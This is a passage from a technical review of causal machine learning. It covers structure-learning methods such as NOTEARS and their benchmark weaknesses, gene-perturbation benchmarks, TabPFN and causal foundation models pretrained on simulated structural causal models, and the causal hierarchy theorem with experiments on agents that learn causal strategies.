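The search itself is also hard. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Many older algorithms change one arrow at a time and check for cycles as they go. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search into a problem for standard numerical optimizers. Their method, NOTEARS, describes a graph of d variables by a d × d matrix W, whose entry in row i and column j is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j. With n observations in the rows of a matrix X, it minimizes

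(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ ‖W‖₁

subject to

h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its direct causes, and the second favours graphs with few arrows. The constraint rules out cycles:

- W∘W squares every entry of W, so that positive and negative effects cannot cancel.
- The diagonal of the kth power of that matrix adds up all routes of k arrows that lead from a variable back to itself.
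- The matrix exponential sums these powers, dividing the kth by k!, and the trace adds up the diagonal.

If the graph has no cycles, only the identity matrix at the start of the series contributes to the trace, so the trace equals d. For two variables with arrows of strength a and b in opposite directions, h = 2 cosh(ab) − 2. This is about 1.09 when both strengths are 1, about 0.01 when one is 1 and the other is 0.1, and zero only when an arrow disappears. Because h changes smoothly, an optimizer can follow its gradient towards a graph without cycles.

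The method fits in about 50 lines of Python. In simulations, it clearly beat fast greedy search, a leading older algorithm, on graphs with many arrows. The two tied on real measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in immune cells. Each algorithm's graph needed 22 arrows added, removed or reversed to match biologists' consensus network of 20 arrows, which is two more changes than a graph with no arrows would have needed.

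### Sorting by variance

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced much of this success to an unintended pattern in the simulated data. In an equation such as B = wA + N, where N is independent noise, the variance of B is w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of N. Researchers usually drew arrow strengths such as w at random, with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, so variance tended to grow from causes to effects. Reisach and colleagues measured this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that end in a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance.

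Minimizing squared error relies on this pattern. Suppose that w and both noise variances are 1, so A has variance 1 and B has variance 2. The true graph, A → B, leaves a total error of 1 + 1 = 2, which is lower than the 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 left by B → A. Recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its variance by 100. The errors then become 101 for A → B and 52 for B → A, so minimizing squared error selects the reversed graph.

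Reisach and colleagues wrote a baseline, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, dropping weak predictors. It matched NOTEARS and a successor, GOLEM, on the raw simulated data. NOTEARS did far worse when every variable was rescaled to variance 1, and neither it nor GOLEM then recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class.

On non-linear simulations, they tried an even cruder method, which draws an arrow from each variable to every variable with a higher variance. The table gives the average number of variable pairs for which the resulting graph would lead to a wrong prediction about an intervention.

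| Simulated graph | Sorted by variance | Sorted at random |
|---|---|---|
| Random links, few arrows | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| Random links, many arrows | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| A few hubs, few arrows | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| A few hubs, many arrows | 7.6 | 59.5 |

In the immune-cell data, varsortability was only 0.57. Even after rescaling, correlations between neighbours in a simulated chain tend to get stronger from cause to effect, so a simple rule can guess the chain's direction more often than chance, although the two directions are equivalent in theory. The acyclicity constraint is mathematically exact, but success in such simulations was poor evidence that NOTEARS would find causes elsewhere.

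### Tests on real gene experiments

Gene experiments are a harder test. With CRISPR, biologists can suppress a chosen gene in a cell and measure how active the other genes are. This is close to an intervention in Pearl's sense, and interventions should narrow an equivalence class. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from such experiments on two human cell lines, with more than 160,000 cells from each. The experimenters suppressed 622 genes in one line and 383 in the other.

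Nobody knows the true graph, so the benchmark holds back a fifth of the cells for scoring. Its main score for a predicted arrow from gene A to gene B is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far B's distribution moves when A is suppressed. A second score, the false omission rate, is the share of unconnected pairs in the predicted graph where suppressing one gene significantly changes the other.

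Methods that used the interventions did no better overall than those that ignored them. On the leukaemia line K562, the interventional algorithm GIES had an average distance of 0.155, against 0.164 for GES, its observational counterpart, and 0.171 for sortnregress. DCDI-G, a descendant of NOTEARS that does model interventions, had the highest average distance, 0.183, but its graphs missed many effects. The number of genes was part of the problem, because most of the algorithms could not handle them all at once. Chevalley and colleagues therefore ran those algorithms on groups of 30 to 50 genes, which hides any common cause outside the group.

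A public contest followed, and *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports its results. The table shows some of the K562 results.

| Method | How it works | Average distance (higher is better) | False omission rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, top 1,000 pairs | Ranks pairs by how much suppressing one gene changes the other's average activity | 0.590 | 0.170 |
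| BetterBoost | Combines a significance test for that change with a predictive score | 0.447 | 0.165 |
| SparseRC | Fits linear equations under the NOTEARS constraint | 0.357 | 0.165 |
| DCDI-G | Fits neural networks under a similar constraint | 0.183 | 0.182 |
| GIES | Adds and removes arrows to improve a score | 0.155 | 0.183 |

Several entrants tried to fine-tune DCDI and made no significant gains, so poor tuning probably does not explain its low score.

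The scoring favours mean difference, which ranks pairs by nearly the same quantity that the benchmark then measures in other cells. Neither the method nor the score separates direct effects from those that pass through other genes, as a causal graph is supposed to do. Mean difference also gives no results for genes that nobody has suppressed. SparseRC does, and it deletes the arrows into each suppressed gene, as do() requires. With a quarter of the interventions available, SparseRC ranked second on K562 and tied for second on the other cell line, behind mean difference both times.

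Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested methods on simulated cells, where the true graph is known, and on real melanoma cells. They scored graphs from 0 to 1, combining the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found and giving more weight to the first. With ten genes and no measurement noise, DCDI scored 0.90 and AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated graphs, scored 0.92. Mean difference scored 0.80, partly because it counted indirect effects as direct ones. Modelling the graph therefore helps under good conditions, but mean difference did best with 40 genes, a few of them hubs, and realistic noise.

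It also tended to score highest on the melanoma cells, though by measures with the same bias as CausalBench's. The disagreement between methods is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on which score is used. When Sprengel and Velten used all 221 suppressed genes, no two methods' graphs shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows, so at most one of those graphs can be close to the truth.

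Biologists use causal discovery. In *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025) applied a new method to experiments on 788 genes and found a network with a few highly connected hubs. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model that predicts the outcomes of missing experiments. Leading methods from the CausalBench contest overlooked fewer effects when given those predictions.

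Researchers clearly do run formal causal discovery methods, and on clean simulated data the formal steps make a measurable difference. CausalBench is widely used, including by people who did not build it, but causal algorithms have shown no consistent advantage on its real data. Amazon's deployed tool for diagnosing network faults uses a form of causal discovery.

### Recovering the variables themselves

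All these algorithms start from variables that someone has already defined, such as the activity of a gene, but a robot's camera supplies only pixels. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) set out a programme for learning the variables too. A network would turn raw data such as images or text into high-level variables, like the positions of objects, and learn the mechanisms that connect them. They expected most changes in the world to alter only a few mechanisms, so a system could adapt to a new situation by relearning those and reusing the rest. In comparing types of model, they list statistical models as learnable from data but put a question mark beside causal ones.

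The mathematical obstacle resembles the problem of equivalence classes but is worse, because infinitely many sets of variables can fit the same images equally well. Suppose two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance determine an image. Rotating the pair by any angle gives two new variables that are also independent and Gaussian, and a network that reverses the rotation before generating the image produces the same images.

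The main positive results use interventions to rule out these alternatives. A typical theorem assumes that each image corresponds to exactly one setting of the hidden variables, and that for every hidden variable there is a data set in which an intervention changed only that variable's mechanism. Given enough data and some restrictions on the equations, a model that fits all the data sets must recover the true variables, except for their order and units. Rotated variables no longer fit, because a change in one true variable would show up in both of them. Simon Buchholz and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2023 for hidden variables with linear equations and Gaussian noise.

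*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) reports a test on an optical experiment designed to satisfy the core assumptions of theorems in causal representation learning. The researchers controlled the inputs, so they knew the true causes, but none of the methods they tried recovered those causes. Most of the methods also failed on simple simulated images, so the complications of real optics cannot fully explain the failures. The methods carry out formal causal steps, but this test gives no evidence that those steps help on a real system.

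### The dispute over synthetic experiments

In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue that weak evaluation is holding back the adoption of causal machine learning. They blame the way researchers use synthetic data, though many critics blame synthetic data itself. Real data sets with known causal answers are scarce, and none exist for counterfactuals. Only a simulation lets a researcher change one condition, such as the amount of hidden confounding, and hold everything else fixed. Poinsot and colleagues want researchers to state exactly how they generated their data, add complications one at a time, and test methods on data that violate the methods' assumptions.

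Two experiments by Poinsot and colleagues show problems that current practice can miss. The first tested RealCause, which fits a model to real data and then generates realistic test sets with a known treatment effect. In RealCause's published test, the generated effect differed from the true effect of 4.02 by 0.17. When Poinsot and colleagues repeated the test with 20 random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. On other versions of the data set, it reached 9.45. In the second experiment, they trained CausalNF, a network that estimates counterfactuals, on data that two different SCMs could have produced, as in the two accounts of kidney stones. CausalNF repeatedly learned the same SCM, so its estimates were badly wrong whenever the other was true.

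The critics mainly object that a simulation contains only what its designer thought to include. Amanda Gentzel and colleagues made this argument in 2019 and called for tests against real interventions. Researchers also tend to choose simulations that suit their own methods. In 2021 Alicia Curth and colleagues slightly changed how a standard benchmark generated its outcomes, and the ranking of methods changed significantly.

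The history of causal discovery supports both critics and defenders of testing on simulated data. As the critics would expect, NOTEARS performed far better in simulations than on real data. But researchers needed controlled simulations to find out why. Reisach and colleagues rescaled the variables, and Sprengel and Velten later added measurement noise.

The claim about adoption is weaker. Better simulations would probably have exposed these faults sooner, but they would not have made the algorithms more accurate on real cells, and poor accuracy is reason enough for a practitioner not to use them. Poinsot and colleagues describe rigorous simulation as necessary but not sufficient for adoption, and want real experiments alongside it.

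## Structural causal models as a source of training data

Researchers in causal discovery draw random SCMs to test their algorithms. Since 2022, developers of a new kind of prediction model have drawn random SCMs to generate its training data. Their models may be the most widely used product of SCMs in machine learning, although the developers wanted better predictions rather than estimates of the effects of actions.

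### How TabPFN learns from invented tables

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on a very large number of tables that can make predictions on a new table without retraining. The best-known family is TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022. Older methods, such as gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), are trained from scratch on each table. TabPFN takes the whole table as input and fills in the missing labels in one pass. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it uses the labelled rows much as a language model uses examples in a prompt.

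Pretraining repeats the same steps many times:

1. Draw a random causal graph.
2. Draw a random equation and noise distribution for each variable.
3. For each row, draw noise values and compute the variables in the order of the arrows.
4. Choose one column as the target and hide its values in some rows.
5. Let the transformer predict the hidden values, and adjust its weights to make the correct answers more probable.

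Suppose the generator draws four variables, with the arrows A → B, A → C, B → D and C → D and these equations:

A = U₁

B = A² + U₂

C = max(0, A) + U₃

D = B − C + U₄

If the noise values for a row are −2.0, −0.3, 0.2 and 0, then A = −2.0, B = 4 − 0.3 = 3.7, C = 0.2 and D = 3.5. Suppose also that the generator chooses B as the target and labels values above 1.1 "high". Four rows might look like this:

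| Row | A | C | D | B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | high |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 | high |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | low |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | low (hidden) |

The transformer gets A, C and D for all four rows, but labels only for the first three. If it gives "low" a probability of 0.8 in row 4, its loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. With a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. The network can use both A, which is a cause of the target, and D, which is an effect. The procedure involves no interventions on the variables.

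Real generators work on a larger scale. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) publishes one that draws between 2 and 52 variables and fills 1,000 rows. Most of its equations are small random neural networks, and a few are decision trees fitted to noise. According to the paper, TabPFN's second version was trained on 130 million tables.

Averaged over enough tables, minimizing this loss pushes the network's output towards

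p(y | x, rows) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | rows) dφ

where x is the new row, "rows" are the labelled ones and φ is a process that could have generated the table. In words, the network approximates the average prediction of all the SCMs the generator can draw, weighted by how well each explains the labelled rows. In Bayesian terms, the generator is the prior, the set of assumptions held before seeing any data. Samuel Müller and colleagues proposed such "prior-data fitted networks" in 2021, which is where the letters PFN come from. The idea works with any generator, causal or not.

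### Current versions and their users

The largest tables that TabPFN is meant to handle have grown a thousandfold in rows since the first version.

| Version | Published | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

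*TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that TabPFN version 2 was the first tabular foundation model to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from the Freiburg company Prior Labs, reports that the current version ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. The core model beat AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many models, by 130 Elo points in a fifth of the time. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 68% of comparisons. Competitors include EXAONE-Tabular and TabICLv2, whose predecessor TabICL has a public generator.

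TabPFN-3.5 is weaker on groups unseen in training, such as a new hospital, and on data from a later period. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on such cases in one benchmark, though TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Pretraining on tables from random SCMs has therefore not solved the problem of new environments, and there was little reason to expect it to, because a standard generator draws a table's labelled and unlabelled rows from the same SCM.

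Prior Labs counts hundreds of published applications and millions of downloads. The works cited in *Beyond IID* (2026) apply TabPFN to slope stability, algal blooms in rivers, breast cancer scans and the risks of surgery. Download and publication counts don't measure actual use or deployment, but people outside the research teams clearly rely on these models, and many groups report results on the benchmarks.

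### Does the causal part do the work?

The argument for generating training data from SCMs is that real tables come from causal processes, so random causal processes should produce realistic tables. But the network only learns to predict one column from the others, which is association. As with a diagnostic Bayesian network, its answers do not depend on reading the arrows in the graph as causes. The arrows affect what the network learns only by making some kinds of training table more likely than others.

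TabPFN version 2 changed both the generator and the architecture, so comparing it with version 1 cannot isolate the generator's effect. *MITRA* (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, kept the network fixed and changed only the generator. It scored models by AUC, which for a yes-or-no label is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model pretrained only on SCM tables averaged 0.857 on real data, while models pretrained on tables from five tree-based generators averaged between 0.831 and 0.849.

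This favours SCMs but does not show that the causal graph is responsible. The tree-based generators draw the features from a simple distribution, such as independent normal variables, and use trees only to compute the target. SCM generators make the features depend on one another and also use other kinds of function, and either difference could explain the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the SCM-trained model performed poorly on some kinds of tables. On tables from one tree-based generator, it scored 0.751, compared with 0.871 for a model trained on that generator. They therefore pretrained their own model, Mitra, on a mixture of SCM and tree tables. With fine-tuning, Mitra averaged 0.905 over three classification benchmarks, against 0.901 for TabPFN v2, and had the best average rank.

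Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) compared 11 generators in *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*. They trained the same small transformer on 250,000 tables from each and tested it on 16 real classification tasks from TabArena. The table shows seven of the results.

| Source of the training tables | How it works | Average AUC | Average rank of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions | Applies random neural networks or Gaussian processes to random inputs | 0.866 | 2.94 |
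| SCM mixture | TabICL's generator, with both network and tree equations | 0.865 | 2.69 |
| SCM with network equations | The same, without trees | 0.864 | 3.50 |
| Fitted forests | Fits trees to random data and uses their predictions as targets | 0.855 | 5.50 |
| Real tables, random target | Picks any suitable column as the target | 0.844 | 7.31 |
| SCM with tree equations | TabICL's generator, without networks | 0.836 | 6.88 |
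| Real tables, original target | Keeps the column that the data set's makers chose | 0.781 | 10.19 |

Plain random functions did as well as the SCM mixture. Changing the equations inside the SCM from networks to trees lowered the score by 0.028, while the top two generators differed by only 0.001. So the kind of function seems to matter more than the causal structure.

Türkmen and colleagues urge caution because many of the differences are small. Their tables had at most 16 features and 512 rows, and the generators came from different software libraries with different preprocessing. A clean ablation would keep the same functions and preprocessing and remove only the graph.

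The two rows for real tables suggest another reason SCMs are useful. Predicting a randomly chosen column gave much better results than always predicting the original target, probably because it turns one table into many tasks. An SCM provides this variety automatically, since any of its variables can be the target. Pretraining on real tables can also work well on a larger scale, as it does for TabDPT, a competitive tabular foundation model. Junwei Ma and colleagues found in 2025 that even a single real table can be enough for a model to generalize if researchers vary the targets and features.

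*Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) tests components of a generator called O'Prior. All of its variants begin with an SCM, so the comparison shows what to add to an SCM but not whether to use one.

| Generator | AUC on 21 TabArena tasks | AUC on 31 OpenML tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| O'Prior, one family of functions per SCM | 0.788 | 0.741 |
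| The same, plus hidden confounding, misleading shortcuts and shifts | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| The same, plus missing values, outliers and other defects instead | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| O'Prior, several families of functions within one SCM | 0.834 | 0.823 |

Combining different families of functions, such as trees and Gaussian processes, within one SCM produced the largest gain of any single component. Adding hidden confounders and shifts, the complications most central to causal theory, helped less. Bouadi and colleagues expect those additions to matter more on shifted test data.

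The low baseline scores give reason to doubt the ranking. TabICL's generator scored 0.636 in Bouadi and colleagues' experiment but 0.865 in Türkmen and colleagues', which used the same lightweight transformer design. The test sets differed, but Bouadi and colleagues also trained on only 40,000 tables per generator instead of 250,000. Some generators may need more training, in which case the ranking would change if they got it.

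### Tables that do not resemble real ones

TabICL's synthetic tables differ from real ones, which is evidence against the idea that SCMs help by imitating the processes behind real data. *Mind the Gap?* (Davies, de Menezes e Silva Filho and Ajmeri, 2026) compared them with tables from the web and from the competition site Kaggle. A classifier given summary statistics, such as histograms of the columns and of their correlations, told synthetic from real tables almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99). By a nearest-neighbour measure, the synthetic tables covered only about 9% of the web tables. Trying more than 86,000 generator settings hardly helped.

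Davies and colleagues found no clear relation between TabICL's accuracy on a real table and how closely that table resembled the synthetic tables used to train it. They call this result preliminary, and their statistics may not capture the kind of resemblance that affects accuracy. Türkmen and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on data from one of the least realistic generators was still competitive.

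The generators also leave out most of what makes an SCM causal. Reuter and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, existing generators for tabular foundation models are not "natively causal" and do not directly produce interventional data, apart from a few simple ones built for causal tasks. They add that the makers of the leading commercial models, including TabPFN, have not disclosed whether their current generators are SCMs. Two of the paper's co-authors work at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN.

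In one such generator, built by Reuter and colleagues, intervening on a variable usually gave much the same outcome distribution as conditioning on it. They drew 10,000 SCMs, picked a treatment and an outcome at random in each, and compared P(y | do(t)) with P(y | t). A statistical test detected a difference in 12.6% of the SCMs, when about 5% would be expected by chance. This is partly because many of the pairs were barely related, with more than half having a rank correlation below 0.05. Pretraining on such tables would therefore do little to teach a network to distinguish causation from correlation, even if the training objective required it.

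*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It trained a decoder to read causal graphs out of TabPFN v2's internal representations, and found the causal information concentrated in the middle layers. This shows that the representations contain information about the graph, but not that TabPFN uses it when it predicts.

SCMs serve here mainly as a convenient way to generate tables whose columns depend on one another in many different ways. The public generators compute their tables from SCMs, which is a formal step, but they need neither the do-operator nor d-separation. This family of methods is widely used, although controlled comparisons have not shown that the causal graph itself improves predictions.

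### Pretraining on interventions

Causal foundation models use the same recipe with one change, which makes the do-operator essential. The network still receives an ordinary observational table, but now has to predict what an intervention would do. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe the training:

1. Draw a random SCM and generate an observational table from it.
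2. Replace the treatment's equation with a fixed value.
3. Draw new noise and compute the outcomes in the altered model.
4. Train the network to predict those outcomes from the observational table and the treatment value.

In the four-variable example, let B be the treatment and D the outcome. Setting B to 0 in row 2 while keeping that row's noise gives D = 0 − 0.2 + 0 = −0.2 instead of 3.5. This is a counterfactual for that row because the noise is unchanged; with new noise it would be an interventional outcome. No real data set contains both outcomes for the same row, so these models depend on simulation far more than ordinary tabular models do.

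The first causal foundation models differ mainly in which SCMs their generators may draw. Do-PFN (2025) allows many kinds of graph, including some where the data cannot determine the effect, and is supposed to report more uncertainty in those cases. CausalPFN draws only SCMs that satisfy ignorability. CausalFM has separate models for back-door adjustment, the front-door setting and instrumental variables. FairPFN belongs to the same family but addresses fairness.

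Pretraining does not remove the limits on identification. Stith and colleagues cite a proof that, as the observational table grows, CausalPFN's estimates converge to the true effect only if the effect is identifiable in every SCM the generator can draw. Reuter and colleagues give an example in which T causes Y, with linear equations and Gaussian noise, so the direction cannot be determined from the data. A model trained on all graphs outputs an even mixture of the answers for the two directions. When given the information that T causes Y, it outputs the correct answer.

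The main experiment tests how much causal information helps. It uses the same generator to train a purely predictive model and two models of interventions, one with no causal information and one that accepts partial knowledge of which variables cause which. In the tests, this knowledge was equivalent to assuming ignorability. The table gives the error in the estimated average treatment effect, as a fraction of the true effect, on four data sets from the RealCause benchmark.

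| Data set | Predictive model | Interventions, no causal information | Interventions with causal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| ACIC | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| CPS | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| PSID | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

Training on interventions alone did not reliably help, and made the estimates worse on ACIC and CPS. Adding the causal information gave the lowest error on three of the four data sets. Reuter and colleagues attribute the failure on PSID to a severe imbalance between treated and untreated people, and report substantial benefits after correcting it. This is a proper ablation, and it shows that the causal step made a difference. But some of the remaining errors are too large for practical use, and Poinsot and colleagues questioned the reliability of the benchmark, RealCause.

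CausalPFN did best overall on RealCause, whose data satisfy exactly the assumption CausalPFN was trained on. When Reuter and colleagues generated data that violated the back-door criterion, their model's lead over CausalPFN and CausalFM grew substantially. Users of a specialized model therefore still have to decide whether its assumptions hold, as DoWhy's users do when they draw a graph.

*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduced CausalFM and calls its performance "competitive" with that of methods trained for each task. Stith and colleagues go further, describing the leading causal foundation models as equal to or better than such methods. Jesse Cresswell, one of those colleagues, also helped develop CausalPFN.

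TabPFN-CFM, from researchers at Cambridge and the drug company GSK, covers more of the theory than the others. Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) trained it to answer observational, interventional and counterfactual questions and to predict the causal graph, as described in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*. The next table gives its mean squared error on interventional questions. The last column gives the error of the best of four standard effect estimators built on TabPFN-2.5.

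| Test | TabPFN-CFM | TabPFN-CFM given the graph | Do-PFN | Best standard estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated SCMs with unfamiliar equations | 0.765 | 0.739 | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| Amazon sales | 0.455 | 0.463 | 0.593 | 0.964 |
| Law school admissions | 0.904 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.928 |

TabPFN-CFM has a clear advantage in the first two tests and is about level with Do-PFN in the third. The graph adds little in any of them. On purely observational questions about the simulated SCMs, TabPFN-CFM and the best standard estimator were close (0.537 and 0.565), so most of TabPFN-CFM's advantage on those SCMs is specific to interventions. The sales and admissions data are only partly real, because the "true" effects come from causal models that researchers fitted with DoWhy.

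TabPFN-CFM recovered the arrows of simulated graphs with an AUC of 0.889, compared with 0.685 for the PC algorithm. However, NOTEARS's success on simulated graphs was a poor guide to its performance on real data.

A further limitation of TabPFN-CFM is that its counterfactual predictions require the counterfactual values of all the other inputs, as *CAFE* points out. If a drug affects blood pressure, for example, a user would have to know what a patient's blood pressure would have been on that drug before predicting how the patient would have fared on it. *CAFE* presents a rival model that needs less information and is unrelated to the feature-building program of the same name described earlier.

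Developers of causal foundation models also lack a real-data benchmark comparable to TabArena. Reuter and colleagues write that developing practical general-purpose models requires comprehensive real-world causal benchmarks, which do not yet exist.

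## Whether a learning system needs an explicit causal model

Causal foundation models learn about interventions from simulations that their developers provide. Pearl's 2018 argument implies that something like this is unavoidable, and that a machine that learns only from data will never reason about causes unless somebody gives it a causal model. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which is the mathematical basis for this argument.

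### The causal hierarchy theorem

Two structural causal models (SCMs) agree at a level of Pearl's hierarchy if they imply the same answer to every question at that level. A level collapses into the one below it if every SCM that agrees with the true one at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. Observational data would then be enough to answer every question about interventions, or experimental data to answer every counterfactual question. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that the SCMs for which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

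Observations alone never determine the effects of all interventions, because for any structural causal model (SCM), another one produces the same observations but different effects. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also makes this point. Experiments, however, are sometimes enough to determine every counterfactual, as when X is a coin toss and Y always copies X.

A pair of small models from Bareinboim and colleagues illustrates this. Let X be 1 for patients who get a treatment, let Y be 1 for those who survive, and let U₁ and U₂ be fair coins that land on 0 or 1. In the first model,

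X = U₁

Y = U₂

In the second,

X = 1 if U₁ = U₂, and 0 otherwise

Y = U₁, except that Y = 1 if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1

The exception never occurs naturally, because X is 0 whenever the coins differ. It matters only if someone sets X to 1 from outside.

| U₁, U₂ | First model: X, Y | First model: Y after do(X = 1) | Second model: X, Y | Second model: Y after do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
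| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Both models produce each combination of X and Y a quarter of the time, so hospital records would show no link between treatment and survival in either. But treating everyone saves half the patients in the first model and three quarters in the second.

Experimental results likewise do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions. In the kidney-stone example, two models predicted the same results for every possible trial but gave different chances that a patient for whom treatment B had failed would have been cured by A: 14% in one model and 73% in the other.

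More data of the same kind or more computing power cannot help, because the models in each pair agree on all such data. Bareinboim and colleagues caution that the theorem does not show causal inference to be impossible in general. An analyst who adds assumptions, such as a causal graph, can often answer the higher-level question.

### From the theorem to a claim about machines

The theorem concerns data and says nothing directly about learning systems. An argument against causal reasoning in systems that learn from data alone needs three premises, and the theorem supplies only the first:

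- Observational data do not determine the answers to causal questions.
- A system that learns from data alone gets only observational data.
- The system cannot acquire the missing assumptions unless a person writes them in.

The claim that observational data cannot answer interventional questions is easily confused with the broader claim that no data can do so alone. In 2018 Pearl wrote that purely observational information cannot answer interventional questions, and called such information "statistical data alone", but the results of a randomized trial are statistical data too. Lange and Kording similarly write that "when it comes to causality, scale is not enough", then name expert knowledge and different kinds of data, such as data from interventions, as remedies. Only expert knowledge requires a person who already understands the causes. They also point out that an agent that can intervene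 often doesn't need to learn causes from observation.

Many learning systems get more than observational data. Reinforcement learning agents act on their environments, and language models train on text that reports experiments. A model that learns to predict the wording of medical abstracts also learns the results of drug trials, which are estimates of P(recovery | do(drug)), without performing any interventions itself. The theorem still applies to the text if the words are treated as the variables, but it then concerns the effects of changing a word in an abstract, while users ask about patients.

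Whether a system can acquire causal assumptions that nobody wrote in is a question for experiments.

### Learning by trial and error

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on thousands of small causal problems without giving it any notion of cause. In meta-reinforcement learning, rewards adjust the network's weights during training. After that, the weights stay fixed, and the network must solve each new problem using only its short-term memory.

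Each problem was a causal graph with five variables, whose arrows had a strength of −1 or 1. This allows 59,049 graphs, counting every choice of which arrows to leave out. The network never saw one of the variables, which could therefore act as a hidden confounder. Each problem had two phases:

1. Information: the network had four steps to learn about the graph. In one version of the experiment it set a variable of its choice to 5 at each step and saw what happened to the others. In another it could only observe.
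2. Quiz: the environment set one visible variable to −5 and told the network which. The network then picked a variable and got that variable's value as its reward.

Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and avoiding the variable at −5 earns 0. To pick the highest value consistently, the network has to account for what the intervention changes. Suppose B equals −A plus noise with the same variance as A. In passive data, when B is −5, A is about 2.5 on average, so a learner relying on association would pick A. But an intervention that sets B to −5 leaves A at about 0.

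Dasgupta and colleagues tested the networks on 408 graphs that had not appeared in training, even in relabelled form. They found that the networks chose informative interventions, inferred effects from passive observations and made counterfactual predictions. In one example from the tests, a baseline that made the best possible use of associations made the mistake of reasoning backwards from effect to cause. A trained network avoided this mistake, although it had only observed the problem without intervening.

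This does not contradict the theorem, because the quiz rewards during training had given the network the results of many interventions. Every arrow in the graphs also ran from an earlier variable to a later one in a fixed order, and the network may have learned to rely on that. The network therefore got its causal assumptions from training rather than from a programmer, although the researchers used formal causal models to build the training problems.

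### Learning from other people's experiments

Language models learn mostly from text that others wrote, so an agent that never acts during training is a closer comparison. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone could become a scientist by reading a textbook of past experiments. They trained a network only to imitate records of an expert's actions.

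The expert faced a new causal graph with five variables, A to E, in every episode. It intervened on each variable in turn, worked out the graph, and then took the best action to maximize a variable named in its instructions. In all the training graphs, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, though a common cause could make the two correlate. In the test graphs, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from that influence to E. To do well, the network had to use its own experiments to discover an effect that never appeared in training.

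The network earned close to the best possible reward in these tests. Its choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two based on correlations and two on repeating whichever experiment had worked best. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, the network learned to experiment only on those five, including in combinations missing from its training data.

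Follow-up tests showed that the network had to intervene during the test and that observing was not enough, as one would expect from the hierarchy theorem. The network passively learned a procedure for finding causes, and it got the facts about each new graph from its own experiments. Although this training was passive, its records were full of interventions, so they were not observational in Pearl's sense. The expert that produced those records, however, planned with a causal graph, so explicit causal reasoning entered through the data even though nobody built it into the network.

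### Agents that adapt to every shift

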